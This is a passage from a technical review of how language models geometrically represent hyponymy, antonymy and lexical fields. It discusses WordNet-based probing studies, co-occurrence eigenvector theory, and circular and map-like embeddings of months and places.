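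Adding a vector changes each word's score by the inner product of that vector and the word's unembedding, so this requirement means that all animal words must have the same inner product with the animal vector. The vector therefore represents "cat" and "dog" as animals to exactly the same degree. All other words must share another value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the vector's length so that its inner product with each animal word equals the length squared. They expect real models to meet these conditions only approximately.

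Once concepts have lengths as well as directions, we can add and subtract them. The step from "animal" to "bird" separates birds from other animals, and adding the animal vector must not affect that distinction. Under the inner product that Park and colleagues use, it follows that

ℓ(bird) = ℓ(animal) + r(bird), with ℓ(animal) · r(bird) = 0.

Here ℓ is a concept's vector, and r(bird) is a refinement at right angles to the vector for the general concept. This resembles Lyons's later proposal that a hyponym means the same as a more general word plus a modifier.

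As an invented example, let "animal" be (3, 0, 0), "bird" (3, 2, 0) and "fish" (3, 0, 2). The vectors for "bird" and "fish" have a cosine of 0.69 because both contain the animal vector, which acts as a domain component. The lengths show which concept is the hyponym. The squared length of "bird" is 13, which is 9 from "animal" plus 4 from the refinement, so a more specific concept always has a longer vector. Cosine loses this information because it divides by the lengths.

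The theory also determines the inner products that individual words should have with these vectors:

| Word | With "animal" | With "bird" | With the refinement for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| trout | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column distinguishes a trout, which is an animal but not a bird, from a hammer, which is neither. This distinction is close to Lipka's restricted sense of incompatibility, in which words exclude each other on a single dimension. Park and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to find "animal" and its refinements, because the full vectors for "animal", "bird" and "mammal" overlap too much to separate easily.

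One approach represents a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a polytope whose corners are the members' vectors. Three members form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. The polytope lies at right angles to the vector for "animal". The same definition also gives a polytope for {dog, sandwich, running}, so finding a polytope doesn't show that a category is real.

### Testing the geometry on WordNet

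Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma 2B, with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They first whitened the unembeddings by subtracting the average and rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each noun category from 70 per cent of its words and measured how far the held-out 30 per cent extended along it. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out members scored close to 0.

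The category vectors therefore apply to new members. But like the owl test in the opening example, this test may not distinguish a vector for "bird" from one for animals in general. Most random words aren't animals, so either vector could score about 1 on birds and 0 on random words. Testing the "bird" vector on fish and mammals would be more informative.

The predicted right angles also appeared, with a cosine close to 0 between each parent's vector and its child's refinement. This held for nouns and verbs, and for nouns in Llama 3 8B, but the right angles disappeared without whitening.

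*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the method produces this geometry almost regardless of the data. Similar right angles and polytopes appeared with categories of random objects, and even with the unembeddings of an untrained model. The post attributes them to whitening and the number of dimensions. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine within a few hundredths of 0.

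A parent category's vector can be at right angles to the difference between the child and parent vectors even when the categories are meaningless. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Let the six words be a parent category and the first three its child, and represent each category by the average of its word vectors. The inner product of parent and child is 1/6, which is also the parent's squared length, so the parent is at right angles to the difference between child and parent. With word vectors like these, the result requires only that the parent list contain the child list.

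In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described several new ones. When the researchers gave each concept a random parent, the cosines moved far from 0. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cosine would be negative even in a space with no structure. If p and c are unrelated, the inner product of p with c − p is roughly minus the squared length of p. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings but kept the word lists, the right angles remained, as in the calculation above.

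In the most informative baseline, Park and colleagues drew 70 per cent of the words for each category independently, so that the child's list was no longer part of the parent's. The real unembeddings still gave cosines near 0, while the cosines for the shuffled ones moved from near 0 to around −0.2. Bird words left out when estimating "animal" must therefore still share the animal component. This is evidence that a general term and its hyponyms share a component, beyond what the arithmetic guarantees. There is no similar answer to the objection about polytopes.

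Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. The log-odds of an animal word against a plant word rise by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word change by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs still shift by a factor of three or more. These figures follow directly from the unembeddings, whatever the context, so they restate the same geometry as log-odds and give no evidence about earlier layers. They also don't explain where the geometry comes from. Nava and Wyart argue that word co-occurrence can produce a hierarchy without exact right angles.

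### Concepts as lists of attributes

Hyponymy can also be a matter of shared attributes. If every bird has feathers and lays eggs, and every owl does both and also hunts, then the attributes of "owl" include those of "bird". Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, combines this idea, which resembles componential analysis, with the linear representation hypothesis. Each attribute m has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

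v · d ≥ τ.

The points that meet this condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and together they form a half-space. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Adding an attribute can only shrink this region, so the region for "bird of prey" lies inside the region for "bird".

Concepts ordered by inclusion form a lattice, which means that any two have a meet and a join. The meet is the most general concept that falls under both, such as "bird of prey" for "bird" and "predator". The join is the most specific concept that covers both, such as "bird" for "sparrow" and "robin". Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a lattice. But any table of objects and attributes does, even a random one, so the theorem doesn't show that a model organises concepts this way. Evidence for that has to come from how well the lattice matches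 WordNet.

Real vectors don't separate perfectly, so Xiong uses a graded inclusion score. The profile π of a concept lists how far its vector extends along each attribute direction, scaled to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where the sums run over all attributes m and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The φ term gives most weight to the attributes that are strong in B, and the σ term measures how strongly A has them. Suppose the only attributes are flying and hunting, and that "bird" has the profile (1, 0) and "eagle" (0.71, 0.71). "An eagle is a kind of bird" then scores 0.67, and "a bird is a kind of eagle" scores 0.62. The order matters, as it should for hyponymy. However, "a bird is a kind of bird" scores only 0.65, so this isn't inclusion in the logical sense.

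Xiong tested the score on five parts of WordNet. GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled every object, for example with 100 attributes for 7,342 animals. The baselines were a method based on average vectors and a random one. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links that the method finds. They are for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Domain | Attribute directions | Average vectors | Random |
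|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Food | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Events | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 69.6 | 56.8 | 49.8 |

The score of 77.1 is the best for any of the three models, about 30 points above the random baseline but only 10 above average vectors. For plants in Mistral 7B, attribute directions scored lower than average vectors (57.1 versus 60.5). Some of the hierarchy may also have come from GPT-4o's labels, since a model that labels animals one attribute at a time will tend to assign bird attributes to owls. Shuffling these labels among the animals before fitting the directions would help measure this effect.

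The results for meets and joins are less convincing because the two formulas appear to be swapped. By Xiong's definition, a meet must have the attributes of both concepts, but the formula for its profile takes the smaller of the two values for each attribute. If the attributes are flying and hunting, and "bird" is (1, 0) and "predator" is (0, 1), the meet is (0, 0), which describes something that neither flies nor hunts. The formula for joins takes the larger values and gives (1, 1), which describes a bird of prey.

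Xiong reports that the method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than the baselines did. But in the published examples, the meet of "sparrow" and "robin" includes "sparrow", "robin", "warbler" and "finch". Nothing is both a sparrow and a robin, so their meet should be empty. The list looks like a set of similar words and doesn't reflect the incompatibility between them that Lyons's account would require. This weakness would matter a great deal if the framework were applied to semantic fields, as Xiong suggests, with words as objects and components of meaning as attributes.

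### Is there one map for each relation?

In a typed network, each relation might have its own map of the form Wx + b. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) used such maps to approximate how a large model gets from a subject to its answer, and this worked well for some relations but not all. In 2024 Chanin and colleagues used the maps to find directions for concepts, and Sakata and colleagues built on that method.

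Later work suggests that many of these maps are specific to a domain as much as to a relation. This fits Sakata and colleagues' finding that steering worked poorly across domains, and the interchangeable maps that Christ and colleagues found. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which Proietti and Lenci looked for a single direction from parts to wholes in Llama 2 7B, but found directions only for particular categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

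These findings fit a mixture of fields and relations better than a network with only one kind of link. A model may relate "wheel" to "car" in the same way as "pedal" to "bicycle", but use different directions to relate "paw" to "dog". A linguist would call all three part–whole relations because the same inferences hold for each. The model may not represent what the three pairs have in common, or may represent it in a form that a single direction can't capture.

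### Two studies that tested several relations

Most earlier probing studies of relations were about hyponymy, and some of their results depended on which words were in the probe's training data. In a 2020 study of BERT by Ravichander and colleagues, a probe identified general terms with over 90 per cent accuracy when only the general term was new. According to Cao and colleagues, accuracy fell below 60 per cent, close to chance, when both words were new. The probe had probably learned facts about particular words rather than a relation it could apply to new ones.

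Cao and colleagues guarded against this by keeping every form of a test word out of training. They used nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word, so the two senses of "crane" stay separate. The two words in a pair always came from different sentences. The probe computed the pair score xᵀMy for each relation and chose the highest-scoring one. The researchers then subtracted the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors, to correct for what a probe can learn from label frequencies.

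The table gives these corrected F1 scores for the final layer of two models and for fastText, whose vectors don't depend on context. The last column gives the share of pairs that the probe on Llama classified correctly in both orders, with the same correction applied.

| Second word is | Llama 3.1 8B | ModernBERT | fastText | Both orders right (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more general (robin, bird) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
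| more specific (bird, robin) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| the whole (leg, body) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| a part (body, leg) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| a synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| an antonym | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| unrelated | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 | |

The probe detected every relation better than chance, but none well. It was best at recognising that two words were unrelated. It also had trouble with transitivity. It was trained only on direct links and tested on terms two to nine links apart. For Llama, the corrected scores stayed above 0.10 up to six links and fell below 0 at nine. Hyponymy should hold as strictly over nine links as over one, so the probe had learned something closer to graded relatedness.

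Some of the weakness may lie in the probe. For a symmetric relation such as synonymy, a symmetric matrix M would give a pair the same score in either order. Cao and colleagues left the matrices unconstrained and trained the probe on each pair in one order only, so it had to learn the symmetry from the data. With Llama's 4,096-number vectors, each matrix also has nearly 17 million weights, while the data contain only 137 pairs of opposite senses.

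In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) obtained much higher scores with an easier task. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put both words into a sentence such as "Consider A and B together". They averaged the activations over the whole sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five labels, where guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. As in the other study, no test word had appeared in training.

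At its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right for 98 per cent of antonyms, 84 per cent of hyponyms, 75 per cent of hypernyms and 74 per cent of synonyms. Accuracy was lower in two much smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2, but the order was the same. The signal was spread across the middle layers with no clear peak. It was stronger in a layer's full output than in the output of its attention mechanism or feed-forward network alone.

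These scores are compatible with those of Cao and colleagues because the two experiments give the model different input. When both words are in one sentence, the model can compare "dog" with "animal" while processing them, and the probe may be reading the result of that comparison. When the words come from separate sentences, the probe has to recover the relation from two vectors that the model computed independently, which is a stricter test of whether the relation is part of how the vocabulary is arranged. The high scores also depended on the wording. On a sentence pattern that the probe had not been trained on, its accuracy averaged over layers fell from 72 to 47 per cent.

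Diera and Scherp also reversed the pairs and swapped the labels, replacing "animal, dog" with "dog, animal". A probe that had learned direction should be equally accurate in either order. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88 to 81 per cent on the hypernymy pairs and from 89 to 65 per cent on the hyponymy pairs. They conclude that models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. However, a reversed hyponymy pair is a hypernymy pair, so the 65 per cent measures how well the probe recognises hypernymy. It is safer to conclude that the probe learned direction incompletely, and better for some sets of words than for others.

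### Why are opposites hard to tell from synonyms?

"Happy" and "sad" can both describe people, feelings and days, so a model that learns from context is likely to give them similar vectors, as it is with "happy" and "joyful". Linguists have long known about this problem, which Diera and Scherp call the distributional paradox of antonyms. Lyons's analysis makes the similarity less surprising, because two words must concern the same dimension to be opposites on it, as with the invented vectors for "hot" and "cold".

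Critics of Park and colleagues' geometry expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but read a plot as showing them at right angles. Park replied that the plot did not include a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the two concepts. We would expect a small positive cosine from opposites that share a domain, but the cosine alone doesn't show that they are opposites.

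Diera and Scherp compared the average cosine similarity of synonym pairs with that of antonym pairs. In all three models, the two averages were nearly identical by the middle layers, and a slight difference returned only at Llama's final layer. They conclude that cosine similarity doesn't show a distinction that a probe can recover. This is probably right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using cosine similarity, because they computed it on words without a sentence and gave the probe sentences that contained both words.

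Similar contexts can also make synonyms harder to identify. In an experiment by Garcia that Cao and colleagues describe, BERT processed the sentence "we're going to the airport by coach" and versions with "bus" and "bicycle". The representation of "coach" should be closer to that of "bus", its synonym here, than to that of "bicycle". This was true in less than half of such examples for BERT, but in more than half for static word vectors. The shared sentence can apparently affect BERT's representations more than the difference between the words does.

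Antonymy was the easiest relation for Diera and Scherp's probe, but one of the hardest for the language models that Cao and colleagues tested. FastText did slightly better on antonymy than Llama and clearly better than the other models. Cao and colleagues suggest that antonymy depends on particular word forms, as WordNet's designers also thought, and that fastText keeps more information about form. FastText may also have done better because its vectors have only 300 numbers, so its probe had far fewer weights to learn from 137 pairs. Spelling could also explain some of Diera and Scherp's success, because their filters allow pairs such as "happy" and "unhappy", which a probe might recognise by the prefix.

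Neither study tests antonymy in Lyons's narrow sense, which covers only opposites that come in degrees. WordNet gives "hot" and "cold" the same label as "dead" and "alive", although only the first pair comes in degrees. Cao and colleagues used only nouns, such as "day" and "night", and adjectives made up 11 per cent of Diera and Scherp's data. The studies also don't include incompatibility between co-hyponyms, such as "owl" and "robin", as a separate relation. This is a serious gap for research on lexical fields, because incompatibility is what would make the members of a domain limit one another.

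### Does the model use the relations?

A probe can decode a relation that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Diera and Scherp selected the sparse autoencoder features with the largest weights in a probe for each relation. In Llama they took 256 features, less than 1 per cent of the autoencoder's dictionary. They added these features to activations for unrelated word pairs and removed them from activations for pairs that had the relation.

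| Relation | Increase in pairs given the target label after adding features | Pairs that lost the correct label after removing features |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79 points | 62% |
| Hyponymy | 75 points | 41% |
| Hypernymy | 69 points | 35% |
| Synonymy | 66 points | 24% |

Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. Diera and Scherp infer that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, because adding the features easily produces the signal but ablating them often doesn't remove it. The effects in GPT-2 were small.

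But the labels in this experiment come from the probe, not from Llama. A linear probe adds up weighted features, so adding the ones with the largest positive weights necessarily raises its score. The experiment measures how concentrated the probe's evidence is in a few features. Diera and Scherp say they don't claim an effect on the model's predictions, and Llama might not use any of the 256 features when it writes about dogs and animals.

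The steering experiments by Sakata and colleagues, such as moving Paris from France to Germany, are better evidence because they changed the model's own preferences about the parent. Sakata and colleagues distinguish this from a stronger test of whether an edit also fits the wider hierarchy.

A test of whether a model uses hyponymy could remove the link from "owl" to "bird" and then ask the model whether owls lay eggs. If the model relies on the link, it should become less certain that they do, but still answer that owls hunt at night. If it learned about owls' eggs directly from text, its answer may not change, even though a probe could decode "an owl is a bird" perfectly before the edit.

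## Can domains arise from pairwise word statistics alone?

In English text, "owl" occurs near "bird" far more often than near "carburettor". A model could pick up this pattern without representing owls as a kind of bird. Nava and Wyart argue that a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together is enough to separate plants from animals in a vector space. They prove what the geometry must look like for simple word embeddings, then test whether a large language model has the same geometry.

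### From counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur near each other, here within 16 words. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures how far the text departs from this:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Suppose two words would appear together 10 times by chance in a collection of texts, but actually appear together 30 times. Their entry in M* is (30 − 10)/20 = 1. An entry is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and −2 if they never do. No entry can exceed 2. When the actual count is close to the expected count, M* is almost the same as pointwise mutual information, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), an older measure of association.

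Word2vec learns by moving the vectors of words that occur together closer to one another. As Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain, the result approximately reproduces M*, because the inner product of two words' vectors comes close to their entry in the table. M* is therefore roughly the Gram matrix of the embeddings. (Real text also gives M* some negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have, so Nava and Wyart keep only the positive part.)

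The main directions in the embeddings come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector assigns each word a number, and multiplying M* by this list of numbers returns the same list times a constant, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, and the words spread more widely along directions with larger eigenvalues. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

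### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

Nava and Wyart assume that the entry for two words depends, on average, only on the number of WordNet links between them, and that it falls as this number grows. They checked this in English Wikipedia by sampling 5,000 pairs of nouns at each distance. The averages fell roughly exponentially, following the curve

f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235d),

where d is the number of links. At d = 0 the curve compares a word with itself, and 1.967 means that a word recurs near itself about 120 times as often as chance predicts. Words two links apart, such as "bird" and "fish", have an average entry of 0.166, so they meet about 18 per cent more often than chance. At four links the excess is only 1.4 per cent.

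The curve has no extra term for pairs of words from different domains, so it describes similarity that changes gradually, with no sharp boundaries between domains. The hierarchy is built into the distances between words. People who write about birds, for example, tend to mention other animals too. The theory assumes that text has this structure and explains how it shapes the vectors, but not why text has it. The curve also describes averages, and the theory treats the variation of individual pairs around it as noise.

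### Why broad branches separate first

The theorems apply to regular trees, in which every general term at a given level has the same number of terms below it. According to the first theorem, we can choose the eigenvectors so that each is one of two types. Some give the same number to all words at the same level, so they can separate only general words from specific ones. The others separate the branches under one general term by giving positive numbers to one branch, negative numbers to the other and zero to all other words.

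This follows from a symmetry. If we swap the plant branch with the animal branch, every distance in the tree stays the same, and so does the table. A direction that is positive for plants and negative for animals changes sign in the swap. Its effects on words outside the two branches cancel, because each of those words is equally far from both branches.

The second theorem orders the directions by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a direction on which all the words have the same sign, so it doesn't separate any branches. Among the main contrasts, those between large branches have eigenvalues at least as large as those between small ones. Plants therefore separate from animals before birds separate from fish, and daisies separate from poppies after that.

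### Flower, tree, bird and fish

A calculation with four words shows how this works. "Flower" and "tree" are each one link below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are each one link below "animal". Siblings are therefore two links apart. "Plant" and "animal" are both one link below "organism", so a plant word and an animal word are four links apart. The fitted curve gives this table:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
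|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

It has four eigenvectors:

| Direction | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all words together | + | + | + | + | 2.162 |
| plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 2.105 |
| flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.801 |
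| bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.801 |

The eigenvalue for the contrast between plants and animals is 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105, and for the contrasts within a branch it is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. Subtracting the average of the four vectors removes the direction that all the words share. The contrast between plants and animals then has the largest remaining eigenvalue, so a smooth rule about pairs of words has produced a boundary between two domains.

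With four words, the boundary between plants and animals is faint. The cosine is 0.085 between siblings and 0.007 between a plant and an animal, and every word has a silhouette score of only 0.08. The variance ratio is 0.37, compared with 0.33 for four unrelated vectors of equal length. The boundary becomes much stronger as the branches grow, because the small similarities add up. With 50 words directly under "plant" and 50 under "animal", the same curve gives an eigenvalue of 9.4 for plants against animals, while every contrast within a branch stays at 1.801. An embedding with few dimensions would then keep the boundary and lose most of the differences between individual plants.

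But a direction that is positive for some words and negative for others doesn't always mark a boundary. Suppose "icy", "cool", "warm" and "hot" lie one step apart on a line, and the same curve gives their similarities. After we subtract the average, the largest direction gives them the coordinates 0.62, 0.34, −0.34 and −0.62. The signs separate "icy" and "cool" from "warm" and "hot", although all three steps on the original line are equal. In the tree, by contrast, "flower" and "tree" have the same coordinate, and so do "bird" and "fish". Evidence for a domain therefore has to come from the spacing of the words along a direction, because the signs alone would divide even a smooth scale in two.

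### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart needed regular trees of real words. After removing words whose sense was unclear, they had 11,735 nouns, each matched to one WordNet sense. From these they sampled trees of 15 words, with one word at the top and two below each word for three levels. Only 21 general terms, including "organism" and "cognition", had enough words below them. Nava and Wyart took up to 5,000 trees for each term.

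For every tree, they compared the k largest directions that the fitted curve predicts with the k largest in the embeddings:

g(k) = (1/k)‖UₖᵀVₖ‖².

Uₖ and Vₖ hold the observed and predicted eigenvectors. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space and averages k/15 if one of the spaces is random. Comparing whole sets is sensible because some eigenvalues are equal, as in the four-word example. Any mixture of "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" is then also an eigenvector, so the individual directions are not unique.

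In both word2vec and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, the directions matched the predictions much better than when the researchers shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. They also matched better than when the researchers kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled their places, which is a stricter comparison. The match therefore depends on where each word sits in the tree, as well as on the words being related. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 general terms qualified, and most still matched better than in the stricter comparison. Replacing the original falling curve with a power law gave similar results.

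This is good evidence that the coarse-to-fine order is real, but it covers only a small part of the vocabulary and excludes ambiguous words such as "crane". The 5,000 trees from one general term can reuse the same words, so they are far from independent tests. WordNet is also irregular, since "bird" has many more terms below it than some of its neighbours. In an irregular tree the swap changes some distances, so the theorems hold only approximately.

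The most important limit is that the match is much weaker in activations than in unembeddings, which, like word2vec vectors, don't depend on context. When Nava and Wyart used activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match still exceeded both comparisons. They gave the models a single word, such as "Animal", and did not search for the best layer, so a better match may exist elsewhere. But most probes read activations, and for these the theory has only weak support so far.

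Nava and Wyart also tested for the right angles that Park and colleagues derived from what a concept vector ought to do. They applied the same procedure to artificial embeddings built only from the fitted curve. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's was again nearly at right angles to the parent's vector, but not exactly so even without noise. The right angles in Gemma therefore don't require a mechanism for handling hierarchies.

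### Circles, curves and maps

Many sets of words have an order but no hierarchy. January is near February and far from July, and no general term separates the early months from the late ones. Karkada and colleagues apply the same mathematics to words like these. They assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so moving every month forward by one leaves the table unchanged. The eigenvectors are then waves. The slowest pair of waves gives month m the coordinates

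cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12),

which place the twelve months on a circle. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and bend the circle into further dimensions.

The arrangement of the distances therefore determines which shape appears, even with the same curve:

| Arrangement | Four words | Largest direction after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| tree | flower, tree, bird, fish | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
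| line | icy, cool, warm, hot | 0.62, 0.34, −0.34, −0.62 |
| ring | spring, summer, autumn, winter | two equally large directions, which form a circle |

On the ring, separating spring and summer from autumn and winter is exactly as good as separating summer and autumn from winter and spring. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups would have to pick between these splits arbitrarily.

In real text, the statistics for a pair of months depend mostly on the interval between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted months in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average for each interval predicted the values for individual pairs with an R² of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. Karkada and colleagues report that the months also form a circle in the activations of Gemma 2 2B when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

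One of their experiments suggests that the months' positions come mainly from how often they occur with other words, rather than with each other. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level of chance, and the embeddings still formed a circle in calendar order. Other words preserved the pattern, since "ski", for example, occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. In a smaller version of the experiment, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

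This complicates any comparison with Trier's fields. In these embeddings, "March" does get its position from other words, but those words include terms for sports and weather that Coseriu and Lipka would have excluded from the field of months.

Years form an open curve, because the sequence doesn't return to its start. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusual number of Wikipedia articles. For the US states, the largest directions vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts if states' co-occurrence depends on the distance between them. But for Gemma, the researchers left out the largest direction, which mostly distinguished states with two-token names, such as West Virginia.

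Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. They reanalysed activations for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. The angle between two objects in the sky predicted the similarity of their activations with an R² of 0.49. Word statistics from general Wikipedia text showed almost no correlation with this arrangement (0.01), but those from four stargazing guides did (0.22 to 0.45). They chose these four from 24 astronomy books because they showed the correlation, so the result shows that text can reflect the positions of objects in the sky, but not that astronomy books usually do. They also accept that many families of words have no such symmetry, and that applying theorems about embeddings to activations is an assumption that needs testing.

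### Do places form a map or a set of countries?

A smooth map can be hard to tell apart from a set of clusters, even with real coordinates to check against. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) revisits the finding that a linear probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's activations. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an R² of 0.87 for the coordinates. Averaging ordinary word vectors over each place's name gave 0.50 to 0.59. Much of the information is therefore available without processing context, though Llama clearly adds to it.

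Llama mainly adds better sorting of places into countries. Giving every place the average coordinates of its true country yields an R² of at least 0.96, so a probe can score very well without placing anything correctly within a country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every method did worse on that continent than guessing its average position. The "map" therefore consists largely of groups of places, with a modest amount of order within each group.

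This doesn't contradict the results for US states, which all belong to one country and which Karkada and colleagues analysed without fitting a probe to coordinates. But it means a high score for latitude is poor evidence of a continuous map. To distinguish a map from a set of domains, researchers need to check the order within groups, much as the spacing of "icy", "cool", "warm" and "hot" shows whether they form a scale or two clusters.

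### Fields without gaps

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) describe trees, lines and rings in the same terms in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. The distance could be distance in a tree for a hierarchy, the gap between two years for dates, or the angle between two colours on the colour wheel. They suppose that a model represents these values as points on a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve, loop or sheet.

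They also assume that cosine similarity falls steadily with distance for nearby values. They prove that the length of a path along the manifold is then proportional to its length in the original set of values. A chain of short steps between neighbours therefore measures how far apart two distant values are, even though the cosine between them may mean little.

The evidence comes from three examples:

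- **Dates.** In an OpenAI embedding model, the distance between two dates along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with their distance in the calendar. Cosine stopped tracking the calendar for dates that were far apart.
- **Years.** GPT-2 small puts the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order, but spaces recent years more widely. Path length didn't fit the ordinary number of years. It had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release.
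- **Colours.** In the same OpenAI model, colour names lie around a loop in the order of the colour wheel. The match between distances was weaker.

Modell and colleagues turned to the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one failed, so the 0.99 would be more convincing if the same scale worked for another model. They did not test a hierarchy. For the embeddings, they had to keep only a few main directions to get a good fit, and the other directions contained structure that these simple distances did not explain.

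Colour names are still hard to reconcile with the view that fields are clusters. "Red" and "orange" divide a domain between them and exclude each other, so they meet even Lipka's strict conditions for a lexical field. Yet the colour names form a continuous loop with no obvious place to cut it. A gap may separate colours from other domains, but looking for gaps among the colours would miss how they are organised. The loop fits Trier's picture of words covering a domain without a break better than separate clusters would, though it doesn't show that the words limit one another.

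### How much of hyponymy can a symmetric table carry?

M* is symmetric, so a single entry, like a cosine, can't show which word is the general term or even which relation holds. "Owl" is two links from both "animal" and "robin", so the fitted curve gives both pairs a value of 0.166.

The whole table contains more than its separate entries. Take the seven-word tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. With the fitted curve, one of the eigenvectors gives these numbers:

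| Level | Number for each word |
|---|---|
| organism | 0.72 |
| plant, animal | 0.05 |
| flower, tree, bird, fish | −0.35 |

Someone who knew how to read this scale could tell that "animal" is more general than "bird". The scale alone doesn't establish hyponymy, since "plant" is also more general than "bird". But the contrast between plants and animals groups "bird" with "animal". Together, level and branch are enough to show that a bird is a kind of animal, at least in this small, regular tree. This may partly explain why Henderson could train a map to recover the direction of hyponymy from ordinary word2vec embeddings.

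The information about level is fragile, however. Its eigenvalue of 1.73 is only the fifth largest of the seven, so an embedding with few dimensions could lose it while keeping the boundary between plants and animals. The information also depends on the shape of the tree. In the chain "owl", "bird", "animal", swapping "owl" and "animal" leaves every distance the same, so the table doesn't show which end is more general. "Organism" stands out in the larger tree only because the tree branches below it. Pairwise statistics can carry domains fairly robustly, but hyponymy only indirectly, through how words at different levels relate to the rest of the vocabulary.

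### Does it matter where the geometry comes from?

A probe or a plot of the main directions can separate plants from animals even if the model doesn't store two domains. In the four-word table, "flower" and "tree" share a component that "bird" and "fish" lack, so the embedding has domain components in the geometric sense. But the component only summarises the similarities between pairs of words, and nothing in the table represents "plant" as a separate item.

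Barenholtz proposes running the same analysis on ordinary word vectors as a practical check. If they give the same result, the finding may reflect only which words occur together. The check gives only a minimum for what word associations can explain, because a large model learns from far more text and could have much richer associations. Even a clear advantage over word vectors would therefore not prove that a model has something other than associations.

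A model can still use a structure that came from co-occurrence statistics, as the circle of months may have. Karkada and colleagues cite research in which language models use waves like those behind the circle for addition, such as finding the month five months after November. They also cite a model that uses a curved manifold to decide where to break a line of text.

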